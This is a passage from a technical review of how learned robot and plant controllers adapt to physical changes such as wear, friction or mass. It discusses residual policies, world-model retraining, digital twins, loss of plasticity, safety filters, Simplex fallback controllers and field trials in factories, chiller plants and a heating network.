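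HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success within about one to two and a half hours of real-world training on tasks that included inserting computer components. It learned each task from scratch, so these times don't measure recovery from a physical change, which might be quicker. Shi and colleagues object that such methods require tens of minutes to hours of data collection and a lot of human effort, usually need tuning for each task, and must update the policy in every new environment.

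A residual policy limits how much has to change. The original policy π₀ stays frozen, and a small new network δ learns a correction:

a = π₀(o) + δ(o)

where o is the observation. Suppose the slide's response rises to b = 2.2, at which the learned gain of 1 never settles. If the designers let the residual change each command by at most 20%, it can lower the gain to 0.8. Each step then multiplies the error by −0.76, and a 1 mm error comes within tolerance after eleven steps. An unlimited residual could learn a gain of 0.45 and finish in one. The limit protects the machine from a badly trained correction but also restricts what a good one can repair. At b = 2.6, even a gain of 0.8 makes the error grow. The correction module that Jo and colleagues attached to a frozen policy likewise recovered only part of the success lost to a stiff joint.

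Keeping most of the policy frozen is especially attractive for large pre-trained models, because they have billions of weights and there is little deployment data to adjust them with. Shi and colleagues describe two such methods. DSRL works with policies that generate a movement by refining random noise. Different noise produces different movements, so DSRL leaves the policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed it. RLToken learns from a compact summary of what the pre-trained network has computed.

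The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained the large model itself for π*0.6, released in late 2025, using the robot's own attempts and operators' corrections. A second network estimated how close each moment was to success, and the policy learned to distinguish actions that did better than this estimate from those that did worse. The company reported that throughput more than doubled on some of its hardest tasks, while the failure rate roughly halved. These gains show that deployment data can improve a large policy, but they came from practice at a task, and the company did not set out to measure recovery after the machine had changed.

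A fleet can collect such data faster. Twenty arms that each insert a part every thirty seconds make 1,000 attempts in 25 minutes, while one arm needs more than eight hours. In 2016, Levine and colleagues at Google pooled some 800,000 grasp attempts from up to 14 arms. Pooling helps most when every robot faces the same change, such as tighter plugs from a new supplier. If one arm has a worn gearbox, the other nineteen move differently from it. Unless a shared policy can infer which arm it is controlling, training on data from the other nineteen may lead it to send the worn arm commands that no longer suit it.

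### A robot that starts and stops its own retraining

In human-in-the-loop training, people decide when training starts and stops. Domberg and Schildbach automated both decisions with a world model, a learned model that predicts the next observations and rewards. They use DreamerV3, which trains a world model on real experience and then trains the policy mostly on experience that the model generates, so the policy needs far fewer real steps.

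During operation, the model predicts the next n = 15 steps. For each measured variable x, the software later compares the predictions x̂ with what happened:

eₜ = (1/n) · Σ | x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ |, summed over i = 1 to n

Averaging eₜ over all measured variables gives the observation residual, and the same calculation for the reward gives the reward residual. The software tracks the rolling mean and standard deviation of both. If either residual moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, fine-tuning starts, and the robot keeps working while it learns. Fine-tuning uses only data from after the change, because earlier data reflect the old dynamics.

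Deciding when to stop adapting is harder because the world model and the policy affect each other. The policy may stop improving only because the model cannot yet represent the new situation, and the model may look accurate until the policy tries something new. Domberg and Schildbach therefore wait for several signals to settle together: both residuals, the reward, the model's error in predicting the dynamics, the error in estimating long-term return, and the advantage magnitude, which measures how much better the chosen actions are than expected.

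They tested four changes on three robots.

| Robot | Change | Until behaviour settled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | One random joint's gear ratio halved | Under 10,000 steps (2 minutes) | Slightly lower reward and occasional trips |
| Simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot | Three actuators of one hind leg limited to a third of their speed | About 5,000 steps (4 minutes) | Stable walking |
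| Real model car, 1:10 scale | Move from simulation to the real track | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) | Simulation-level reward after about 40,000 steps |
| The same car | Socks over the rear wheels | About 10,000 steps | Slightly slower driving and lower reward |

The ANYmal had trained for 25 million steps before the fault and needed about 0.02% as much new experience to regain a stable gait. Fine-tuning continued well after that, and the slowest of the nine averaged runs stopped 17,000 steps after the fault. In a further run, the signals never settled and the software aborted the attempt. Aborting is useful because a maintenance team can respond to it, but the run also shows that recovery is not certain even from a fault of the same kind.

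On the real track, the car drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and eventually crashed before it improved. The socks then reduced its grip, and it sometimes spun in corners. The reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation residual barely changed. The average hid a sharp rise in the model's error for one variable, the car's rate of turning. If twenty variables have equal errors and one of those errors quadruples, the average rises by only 15%. Separate limits for each sensor would catch such a change sooner, though they could also raise more false alarms.

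Domberg and Schildbach found that larger changes took longer to adapt to, and they see no fundamental reason why the method couldn't handle any change, given enough time and a suitable learning algorithm. They tested only a handful of moderate changes, which is weak evidence for that claim. The comparison between the two car experiments also depends on when the car counts as having adapted. It needed 40,000 steps to regain its simulated reward on the real track, but its behaviour settled after about 10,000, much as it did with the socks.

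They warn that a learning robot has to make a mistake several times before it stops making it, which is usually unacceptable in practice. They suggest that an inspection robot with a damaged joint should perhaps adapt only until it can reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover on another planet has no mechanic, so riskier attempts can be justified.

### Correcting the simulation and retraining in it

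The crashes can happen in a simulator if it reflects the change. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of an xArm5, a small robot arm that had to reach a cube without hitting boxes. A camera updates the positions and heights of the objects in the twin. The virtual arm performs each task one episode, or a second or two, ahead of the real arm. If it succeeds, its commands are sent to the real arm. If it collides or misses the cube, an operator can demonstrate a way round in virtual reality, and training resumes in the twin until the policy succeeds there.

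When the team swapped a small obstacle for a larger one, the old policy collided. Retraining ran for 150,000 steps, about 15% of the original training, and took around two hours with four runs sharing one graphics processor. Ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations converged in five of six runs, and all six final policies passed every test episode. Good demonstrations did not consistently speed up learning.

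Poor demonstrations could severely reduce performance. Two methods that trained the policy to imitate them directly ended with success rates of 0% and 17%. In the team's method, a separate network imitates the operator and influences the policy only through its estimates of future reward. Its two versions reached 83% and 100%. Results in other scenes were less clear. With an added pillar, the team's method reached 83% and ordinary reinforcement learning 0%, but with a tall box the team's method reached only 17%, while direct imitation reached 100%. The operator also needed 230 attempts and 35 minutes to record ten complete demonstrations.

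All these changes were to obstacles or the position of the goal. A camera can measure a larger box, but joint friction that has doubled doesn't show in a picture. Retraining in the twin after a change in friction would be worthwhile only once the twin had been updated through system identification from movement data.

Sometimes it is unclear how an object works. In *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations*, Thierauf and Scheutz had a robot arm build its own simulations of a toy kitchen. A vision-language model identified the objects in the scene and their rough positions. When a cabinet handle might either turn or pull, the software built a separate simulation for each possibility.

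The agent then learned in one simulation what had to happen to the objects, for instance that the cabinet door must open before the food can come out. A conventional motion planner planned the arm's movements, so the distances in the simulation did not have to be exact. In the demonstration, the experimenters made the arm start with the wrong guess. It tried to turn the handle, the effort measured at its wrist showed that this had failed, and the software discarded the simulation in which the handle turned. The arm then pulled the handle and put the food in a pot.

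The correction took one failed attempt on the real cabinet. With five possible handle types and failures this clear, it would take at most four. But the method can only choose among models that its designers supplied. It also had to be told that the food was in the cabinet, and one demonstration in a toy kitchen cannot show how often it would work.

### How much experience adaptation needs

Methods vary widely in how much experience they need to adapt. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics and Machine Fault-Adaptation* (Sufiyan, Golestan and colleagues, 2025) compared five algorithms on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. Each algorithm trained on the healthy arm, then kept training after one of four faults: one joint's range fell from ±3 to ±1 radian, its damping rose fivefold, the motors lost half their power, or the outer link bent by 45°.

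Four of the algorithms were standard reinforcement learning methods. The fifth, a continuous flow network (CFlowNet), learns to choose sequences of actions with probability proportional to their reward. It does this by matching the "flow" into each state to the flow out plus any reward collected there. It therefore keeps several good solutions, which could help when a fault rules out the usual movement. The table shows how many million steps each algorithm needed before its performance levelled off.

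| Algorithm | Reduced range | More damping | Weak motors | Bent link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFlowNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| TD3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| SAC | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| PPO | 3.45 | 4.17 | 3.50 | 4.60 |
| DDPG | 5.70 | 5.90 | 6.10 | 5.52 |

CFlowNet needed the fewest steps for three faults and finished with returns close to or better than those of PPO, the strongest of the standard algorithms. TD3 also levelled off quickly, but at lower returns. CFlowNet did much worse with weak motors, a fault that plant operators would expect to see. Each of its steps also took more computation. With the reduced range, CFlowNet took 27 minutes, while TD3 took 23 minutes for twice as many steps. Sufiyan and colleagues searched for good CFlowNet settings on the healthy arm but mostly used published settings for the other algorithms, which may have favoured CFlowNet.

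Even the best figure, 100,000 steps, is 2,000 attempts at the task. On a line with one attempt every thirty seconds, that is nearly 17 hours of unreliable production. Using standard algorithms like these after a fault is realistic only if a simulator can reproduce the fault.

Preparation can greatly reduce the number of trials an agent needs to adapt. Sufiyan and colleagues cite a six-legged robot by Cully and colleagues that carried a precomputed map of 13,000 gaits and their expected performance. After damage, the robot tried the most promising gait, updated its performance estimates and tried another. It usually found one that worked within three to ten trials, in about 66 seconds on average. This approach required someone to compute the map for that particular robot beforehand, and the map had to include a gait that still worked after the damage.

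Explicit models are another way to reduce the experience an agent needs to adapt. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, an agent that plans with a written model in which gravity, bouncing and other processes have separate entries. When observations differ from the model's predictions, HYDRA searches for a small change to these entries that would explain the difference, then plans with the repaired model. Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA needs few interactions to adapt to certain types of change. An engineer can also read and check the repair.

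A little data can be enough to repair the model of the slide, but only if the model has a term for what changed. If a command of 1 mm moves the slide by 2.2 mm, a model with the single parameter b needs only that observation to set b to 2.2. But suppose the true cause was a constant push of 1.2 mm per step. The slide has overshot by 1.2 mm, so the agent commands a return of 0.55 mm, which the repaired model predicts will move the slide back 1.2 mm. Instead, the push carries the slide a further 0.65 mm the wrong way. More observations won't fix the model until a person or the search adds a term for the push.

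NAPPING, a method by Xue and colleagues, needs no model of the environment. It looks for the situations in which a trained policy now fails and replaces only the action chosen there. In their example, a car's brakes have weakened, so the agent should now brake when a slow vehicle is still far ahead, where it used to accelerate. The rest of its driving can stay the same.

1. After each action, a scoring function compares the result with a threshold. In Angry Birds, a shot that destroys no pig fails.
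2. The software marks the failed situation as a point in the policy network's internal representation, where similar situations lie close together. The new rule covers every situation closer to this point than to any other marked one.
3. When the agent next meets a situation in that region, it tries another action, discarding those that score badly until a good one remains.
4. If the new rule later fails somewhere in its region, the software marks that point too and splits the region.

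Xue and colleagues report that NAPPING adapted to many changes within a few episodes in four simulated domains, while further training of the original agents failed on almost all of them. The method needs a score soon after each action and a short list of alternative actions. A robot arm with three possible speeds for each of seven joints would have 2,187 alternatives to try in every region, so NAPPING would suit a policy that chooses among a few predefined skills better than one that sets motor speeds directly.

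### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A policy that has adapted correctly to a worn part can fail when the part is replaced. Suppose the slide's belt slips until b = 0.5, and further training raises the gain to 2, which again removes the whole error in one step. A technician then fits a new belt, which returns b to 1. Each correction now leaves an equally large error on the other side, so the slide never settles.

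Learning something new can overwrite an older skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The simplest precaution is to save the old weights and restore them after a repair. Another is to mix old records into the new training data. A third is to keep a separate model and policy for each condition and add a new pair when no existing model predicts well. Domberg and Schildbach trace this approach to work by da Silva and colleagues in 2006. It keeps old skills intact, but the agent must learn each new condition from scratch. NAPPING and residual policies leave the original policy in place, so switching off the correction restores the original behavior.

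Domberg and Schildbach deliberately do not try to preserve old skills, because training on records from before the socks would have encouraged the car to keep cornering too fast. They accept that the car may have to relearn if the old conditions return, and they recommend training on several conditions together when changes are known and recur. Many changes in a plant do recur, because maintenance regularly returns worn machines to nominal conditions.

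Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, an effect called loss of plasticity. Researchers disagree about its causes. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect in PPO, a widely used algorithm. The policy draws each action from a bell curve with width σ and a centre μ that the network computes from the observation. A large σ makes the agent try varied actions, but σ often shrinks as training proceeds.

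Learning depends on how the log-probability of an action changes when μ moves:

∂ log π / ∂μ = (a − μ) / σ²

The difference a − μ is usually about as large as σ, so this derivative is roughly 1/σ. The curvature of the training objective grows as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients grow about tenfold and the curvature about a hundredfold. Gradient descent has the same kind of stability limit as the slide, and is stable only while the learning rate times the curvature stays below 2. A learning rate that was safe early in training can therefore cause overshooting later. Measurements over 30 training runs matched these growth rates closely.

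The team then trained a simulated four-legged robot on ground whose friction changed every two million steps. Ordinary PPO collapsed after about four million steps. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but rewards stayed slightly above 2,000, while better methods reached about 4,000. The policy had become stable without regaining its ability to adapt. One of the better methods penalizes large weights, which also keeps σ higher. Ordinary PPO did just as well without the penalty when the team gave it the same values of σ, which suggests that the penalty had helped mainly by keeping σ higher.

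Grieco and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated seven-joint Franka arm. They trained policies to bring the hand to a target position and orientation, then locked the base joint and continued training. In one version they reset σ to its initial value of 1. In the others they left σ unchanged and used three strengths of entropy bonus, a reward for keeping actions varied. The reset policies had solved the changed task after 100 rounds, or nearly ten million simulated steps.

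The team ran one policy per method on a real arm with 50 targets. A perfect pose would score 0.1. The policy with the reset averaged 0.045, while the other three averaged between −0.009 and −0.013. Each method's policy was the median one in simulation, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a lucky choice. However, the statistical test covers only variation between targets, not between training runs.

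Resetting σ is safe in a simulator, but on a production line the random movements it causes could damage parts and tools. The real arm in this experiment ran only the finished policies. A plant that trained directly on its machines would have to restrict the exploration that made the reset work.

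## The case for keeping a conventional controller in charge

Many control engineers would tightly restrict a learning agent, because most industrial steps already have a controller that works. On the electric-motor line of Neuromeka, a Korean robot maker, dedicated machines already wind the coils, dip the circuit boards and weld the stators. Until recently, a worker had to insert three power cables into each motor and solder them, because cables bend and the positions of the holes vary slightly. Giving a learned policy control of the whole line to automate the cable step would put the steps that already work at risk.

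Supporters of this view therefore use learning only for the steps that vary, and surround those steps with controllers whose behaviour engineers can predict. If a new batch of cables makes the learned part fail, the fault stays at one station and the engineers know where to look. Randomization, worst-case training and adaptation are all meant to produce a policy that performs well under the new ξ, but a conventional controller is useful even when the policy performs badly, provided it can take over in time and handle the new conditions itself.

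Conventional controllers also rely on assumptions, as NovPhy's trajectory planner did on normal gravity. A robot that replays taught positions will miss a part that has moved a few millimetres. The case for keeping a conventional controller in charge is strongest where a fixture, a clamp or a feedback loop keeps conditions close to those the engineers assumed.

### A learned module inside a fixed sequence

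*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Neuromeka automated the cable station with two robot arms. A fixed program, the task scheduler, runs the station and calls learned modules as needed.

1. The scheduler starts either a taught motion, which replays stored positions, or a learned module. It gives the module a target, such as one of the motor's three holes.
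2. The module moves the arm. During insertion and soldering, it also estimates the probability that the task is complete.
3. When this probability passes 0.95, the scheduler stops the module and starts the next step.
4. If an insertion takes too long, the scheduler runs a scripted recovery. The robot discards the cable, picks up a new one and tries again.

Taught motions cover the repeatable parts of the work. The table lists the learned parts of the task and the real-world data each needed.

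| Learned part | Method | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning the gripper above a motor | Visual servoing | 8 min 11 s |
| Inserting a cable | Imitation | 19 min 34 s |
| Bringing the soldering iron to the joint | Imitation | 3 min 57 s |
| Finding the holes in the camera images | Training on labelled images | 9 min 7 s |

In visual servoing, a network uses the camera image to predict the movement that would bring the gripper to its target, and repeats this until only a small correction remains. The imitation modules copy movements that people demonstrated by remote control. None of these parts uses reinforcement learning. The team had tried human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning on the real robot for both insertion and soldering, but the policies often settled on poor solutions and needed a lot of human help. Exploration also repeatedly damaged soldering tips and cable tips.

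On the factory floor, the robots produced 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, excluding one stoppage for a solder jam and two because the operator forgot to load cables. Of the 324 cable operations, 322 succeeded (99.4%). Both failures involved a black cable, and each motor has only one, so two motors needed repair. Each repair took about 47 seconds.

Both failures occurred at the handoff between learned and scripted control. The cable tip caught on the edge of the hole, bent and then snapped in, and the vibration briefly moved the cable into the fully inserted position. This pushed the module's estimate past the threshold, so the scheduler stopped the module, and the cable settled only partly inserted. The scheduler followed its rule correctly, but the signal was misleading. The team later required the signal to hold for half a second, a change that needed no retraining.

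The scripted recovery worked better. In about three insertions, the module ran out of time because the cable tip was too large for the hole or the situation was outside its training. The robot then switched to a new cable, and none of these cases ended in a failed joint. A time limit was enough to handle an oversized tip, which is a small physical change.

The robots averaged 159 seconds per motor without interruptions, compared with 141 seconds for experienced operators. Including the pauses when people came close, the robots took 5 hours 10 minutes for 108 motors, or 172 seconds each. Operators take a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of work, which raises their average to about 169 seconds, so output over a shift is nearly equal. The larger benefit is that the operator can do other work while the robots run. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would cut the time for this stage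 of production from 319 seconds per motor to between 160 and 176, and raise the output of the whole factory process by about 5%.

The same scheduler could run a module trained with reinforcement learning, because the scheduler needs only a success signal and a time limit. The small amount of data and the high success rate do not carry over to reinforcement learning, since an agent would have had to explore. The run is also limited evidence on physical change. Motors, cables and holes varied in position and shape, but five hours is too short to show the effects of joint wear, and the company was testing its own system in its own factory.

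### A learned supervisor that sets targets

A learned agent can also run continuously without directly controlling any motor or valve. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used this design for chiller plants, which supply cold water to large buildings. Conventional controllers in these plants hold temperatures, flows and pressures at target values called setpoints. A rule-based program normally chooses the setpoints, but in the experiments a reinforcement learning agent called BCOOLER chose them every five minutes.

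1. BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as the water temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps. Every combination respects 59 limits on the settings.
2. Ten neural networks predict each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measurements that must stay within limits.
3. BCOOLER discards any combination that might break one of these limits. For an upper limit u, it keeps a combination only if μ + σ ≤ u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. The more the networks disagree, the larger the safety margin.
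4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases, it tries a promising but less certain one.
5. The building's control system checks the choice, changes it if necessary and passes it to the local controllers.

If BCOOLER found no permitted combination, or broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the rule-based program took over. The engineers could also switch the agent off by hand if they distrusted its choices. Trane, which supplied the building's control system, then had to switch it back on. A learned controller in a factory heating network also has a conventional fallback.

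Physical changes can still lead to bad setpoints. For example, predictions based on older data become less accurate as mineral deposits build up in a heat exchanger. BCOOLER retrains every day, but ten networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, so σ does not capture every error. The local controllers keep regulating the measured temperatures and flows, so many such errors would probably waste electricity rather than damage equipment.

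### A filter that changes each action as little as possible

An insertion or a fast arm movement needs new commands many times a second. A safety filter checks each command from the policy before it reaches the machine. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) presents a version that uses a model of the machine to predict its behavior.

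1. The policy proposes an action u_L.
2. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in a state where a known controller can keep the machine safe.
3. Among these sequences, it chooses the one whose first action u is closest to the proposal, so it minimizes ‖u − u_L‖².
4. The machine carries out only this first action, and the process starts again.

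If the policy's proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter treats the policy as a black box, so engineers can retrain the policy without redesigning the filter. This version uses a statistical model, and its guarantee holds with a probability the designers choose.

For any such filter, the guarantee depends on the real machine staying within the errors that the model allows for. Suppose a carriage moves parts along a rail towards an end stop. Its brake pads press on the rail with force N, so the carriage slows at a rate of

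a = μN / m

where μ is the friction coefficient and m the loaded mass. From speed v, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At distance d from the end, the highest safe speed is therefore √(2ad). With μ = 0.5, N = 200 newtons and m = 20 kg, a is 5 m/s², and the filter allows up to 1 m/s at 10 cm from the end. If the policy asks for 0.8 m/s there, the filter changes nothing. If it asks for 1.3 m/s, the filter sends 1 m/s.

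Suppose the loaded mass doubles, or oil on the rail halves the friction. Either change halves a to 2.5 m/s², but the filter still uses 5 m/s². It allows 1 m/s at 10 cm from the end, although the carriage now needs 20 cm to stop. Even with the brakes fully on, the carriage hits the end stop at about 0.7 m/s, although the filter approved every command.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. An unexpected movement can leave the machine in a state from which no sequence of actions satisfies the limits, so the filter's search has no solution. They add a second search, demonstrated in numerical examples, that always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. For the carriage, this would help after a brief push, but no search could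 shorten the stopping distance once the brakes were fully on.

### Switching to a verified fallback controller

In the Simplex design, a simpler controller replaces the policy entirely before the machine leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe. Lui Sha described this kind of switching in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes the principle as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers originally used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

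1. Engineers build a simple fallback controller and verify the set of states from which it keeps the machine safe. For the carriage, the fallback applies the brakes fully, and the set contains every combination of speed and distance with v²/(2a) ≤ d.
2. The learned policy runs the machine while a monitor checks the state at regular intervals.
3. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the machine could leave the verified set before the next check. If checks are 50 milliseconds apart, a carriage at 1 m/s travels another 5 cm between them, so the monitor has to switch at 15 cm from the end instead of 10.
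4. If the machine could leave the set, the fallback takes over at once.

Safety depends on the fallback still being able to keep the real machine safe at every switch. Doubling the mass or halving the friction breaks this condition. The monitor switches to the fallback when the carriage is 10 to 15 cm from the end, and the carriage hits the stop at 0.5 to 0.7 m/s. The monitor and the fallback both work as designed, but the engineers verified them for a carriage that brakes twice as hard.

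The engineers can instead verify the fallback for the worst physical conditions they expect. If the mass could double and the friction could halve at the same time, the deceleration a is 1.25 m/s² and the carriage needs 40 cm to stop from 1 m/s. A speed limit based on this deceleration adds about 0.3 seconds to each approach when the brakes are in good condition. This is worst-case design again and still requires a list of possible changes, but a braking manoeuvre described by a single formula is far easier to check than a neural network.

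Researchers disagree about how much to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the effort into verifying the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach and checks the safety of commands during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft, and the aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Checking commands during operation lets a plant use a more capable fallback than it could verify beforehand. But checks that predict the machine's motion still need a model, and a wrong mass in that model would make their predictions wrong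 too.

Simplex designs differ on when the policy should regain control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design as one where the fallback stays in control for good. Its own version can return control to the neural policy and retrain it after it has proposed an unsafe action. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also switches back once the system is safe and stable. Switching back makes sense after a brief disturbance, such as a push, but after a lasting change, such as a worn brake, an unchanged policy may trigger the same switch repeatedly until someone repairs the machine.

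*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex-style layer because distribution shift and incomplete models leave gaps that testing before deployment cannot close. In the carriage example, the monitor's own model is incomplete. A plant could compare predicted and measured braking and switch earlier when they differ, though it would have to detect the difference in time.

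### The readiness of robot foundation models

Robot foundation models, large networks trained on many tasks and often on several types of robot, could take over much more of the control. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed how ready 324 models that can manipulate objects are for industry, using 149 criteria in eleven areas that they derived from the literature on industrial robots. The highest-rated model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria, and the next four met about 11% each.

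| Area | Models meeting at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability and flexibility | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Benchmarking and evaluation | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Precision and accuracy | 16.7% | 1.4% |
| Cost and integration | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

Only 11 of the 324 models met even one safety criterion. Gemini Robotics 1.5 met 44% of the criteria for adaptability but none for precision, real-time performance or integration.

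A language model, GPT-5.1, made all 48,276 decisions by reading the papers that introduced the models. It had instructions to reject any criterion that a paper did not clearly support. An expert checked 447 of these decisions, covering three papers, and counted 31 criteria as met. GPT-5.1 counted 32, and both counted 24 of the same criteria. The reported agreement was 96.6%, but marking every criterion as unmet would have matched the expert 93% of the time. The totals are close, so on these three papers the low ratings did not come from GPT-5.1 being too strict.

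The ratings measure only what the papers document, and some criteria concern parts of the surrounding system, such as logs and safety equipment, that a research paper may not cover. A low rating therefore does not show that a model would fail in a factory, but a plant cannot rely on safeguards that nobody has described. Kube and colleagues recommend layered systems in which engineers can test action generation, verification and safety checks separately. Two of the three researchers work at Siemens, which sells conventional automation, but the Neuromeka tests also support their recommendation. With the same amount of data, a fine-tuned π0.5 was less successful at inserting cables than a conventional camera-guided controller, and the specialized module outperformed both.

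### Do limits remove the agent's gains?

Critics object that an agent limited to what cautious engineers permit cannot find the solutions that would justify using it. This happened when the slide's response rose to 2.6. An unlimited correction could have stabilized the slide, but one limited to 20% could not.

The cooling experiments show that large gains are possible under many limits. BCOOLER and the rule-based program controlled each site on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a commercial building with shops, apartments and a clinic. It stayed within the limits about as often as the rule-based program, which engineers had tuned before the test.

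Some of the savings came from choices that the fixed rules did not make. BCOOLER often ran the cooling towers harder, which used more power there but saved more in the chillers. It also learned to work around a miscalibrated sensor. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, and the supply stayed at 45°F. A cap of 45°F on the chiller's setpoint would have prevented this. Limits on results therefore leave the agent more room than limits on commands, but only limits on commands can be guaranteed, because the agent has to predict whether an action will keep the results within their limits.

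The limits did reduce the savings. At times they conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action. At other times, the rule-based program took actions that the agent would have chosen but was not allowed to take. The engineers relaxed some limits as a result. Nobody ran BCOOLER without limits, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. Three months is also short compared with the months or years over which chillers foul. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) reports a similar gain for a university's chillers, which produced 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity under the agent and 8.03 under a rule-based controller. The agent let the chillers fall below their minimum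 load more often, but only briefly and when little cooling was needed. Strictly enforcing that minimum would probably remove little of the gain.

How much a plant loses when the fallback takes over depends on whether the fallback can do the job. If the rule-based program ran a building a fifth of the time, a 10% energy saving would fall to about 8%, and the building would stay cool. At the motor station, the conventional controllers the team tried could not insert cables reliably enough, so if the learned module keeps failing, a person has to insert them.

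## Does simulation cover the changes that a plant produces?

Whether a plant needs a policy that adapts depends largely on how much harm unsimulated changes cause. Supporters of simulation expect that engineers can list the important changes in advance, because parts have drawings, machines have service records and most wear is familiar. Supporters of adaptation expect the list to miss the harmful changes. Both could be right about the same plant, because a list that contains 90% of the changes may still omit the one that stops production.

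A simulator can also include a change but get its effect wrong. If it doubles the friction but calculates contact forces badly, the policy trains on dynamics that differ from the real machine's. The simulated return J(π, ξ) therefore needs to be close to the real one, even when the list contains the change.

### A heating network where the simulated gain disappeared

Engineers trained a controller in simulation and then ran it on the heating network of the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues analyse the trial in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes only heat. A controllable storage tank lets the plant produce heat when electricity prices are favourable and use it later. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the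 heat sources and the consumers. Its water should be at 70°C when the factory is producing and 55°C when the network only heats the building.

Every three minutes, the agent chose one of three settings for each of the four components, which gives 81 combinations. Each heat source could be off or run at one of two temperatures, and the storage tank could charge, discharge or idle. The agent had to leave a heat and power unit on for at least three hours after it started. Conventional controllers still ran the pumps and valves, and a rule-based program took over whenever the buffer's temperature left its permitted range.

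The engineers calibrated the simulator with measurements from the plant. Over a two-day check, its totals were off by 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas. However, several calibrated parameters ended at the edge of the range the software could search. Lademann and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of remaining model errors or faulty measurements. For example, if the software can set a tank's heat loss anywhere between 1 and 3 watts per degree and settles on 3, the real loss may be higher, or the high value may be compensating for a pipe missing from the model. In the second case, randomizing the heat loss around 3 would only produce variations of a model that still lacks the pipe.

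| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime per start (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller cut operating costs by 18%. Over three days on the real plant, it ran stably and its emissions stayed slightly lower, but it cost about 4% more to run than the rules it was meant to improve on and let the water get much too cold.

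Comparison with the rule-based controller helps separate the possible causes. The simulator predicted that controller's temperature shortfall exactly and its cost to within about 6%. The learned controller's real cost was 19% above the prediction, and its shortfall was nearly four times the predicted value. Model errors seem to have affected the learned controller more, which makes sense because it trained in the simulator, and training favors whatever earns reward there, including behavior that exploits the simulator's errors. The learned controller also switched the storage tank between charging and discharging very often, so it depended heavily on how warm and cold water form layers inside the tank, which three sensors per tank capture poorly. The model could have a large error in this layering that doesn't show up in two-day energy totals.

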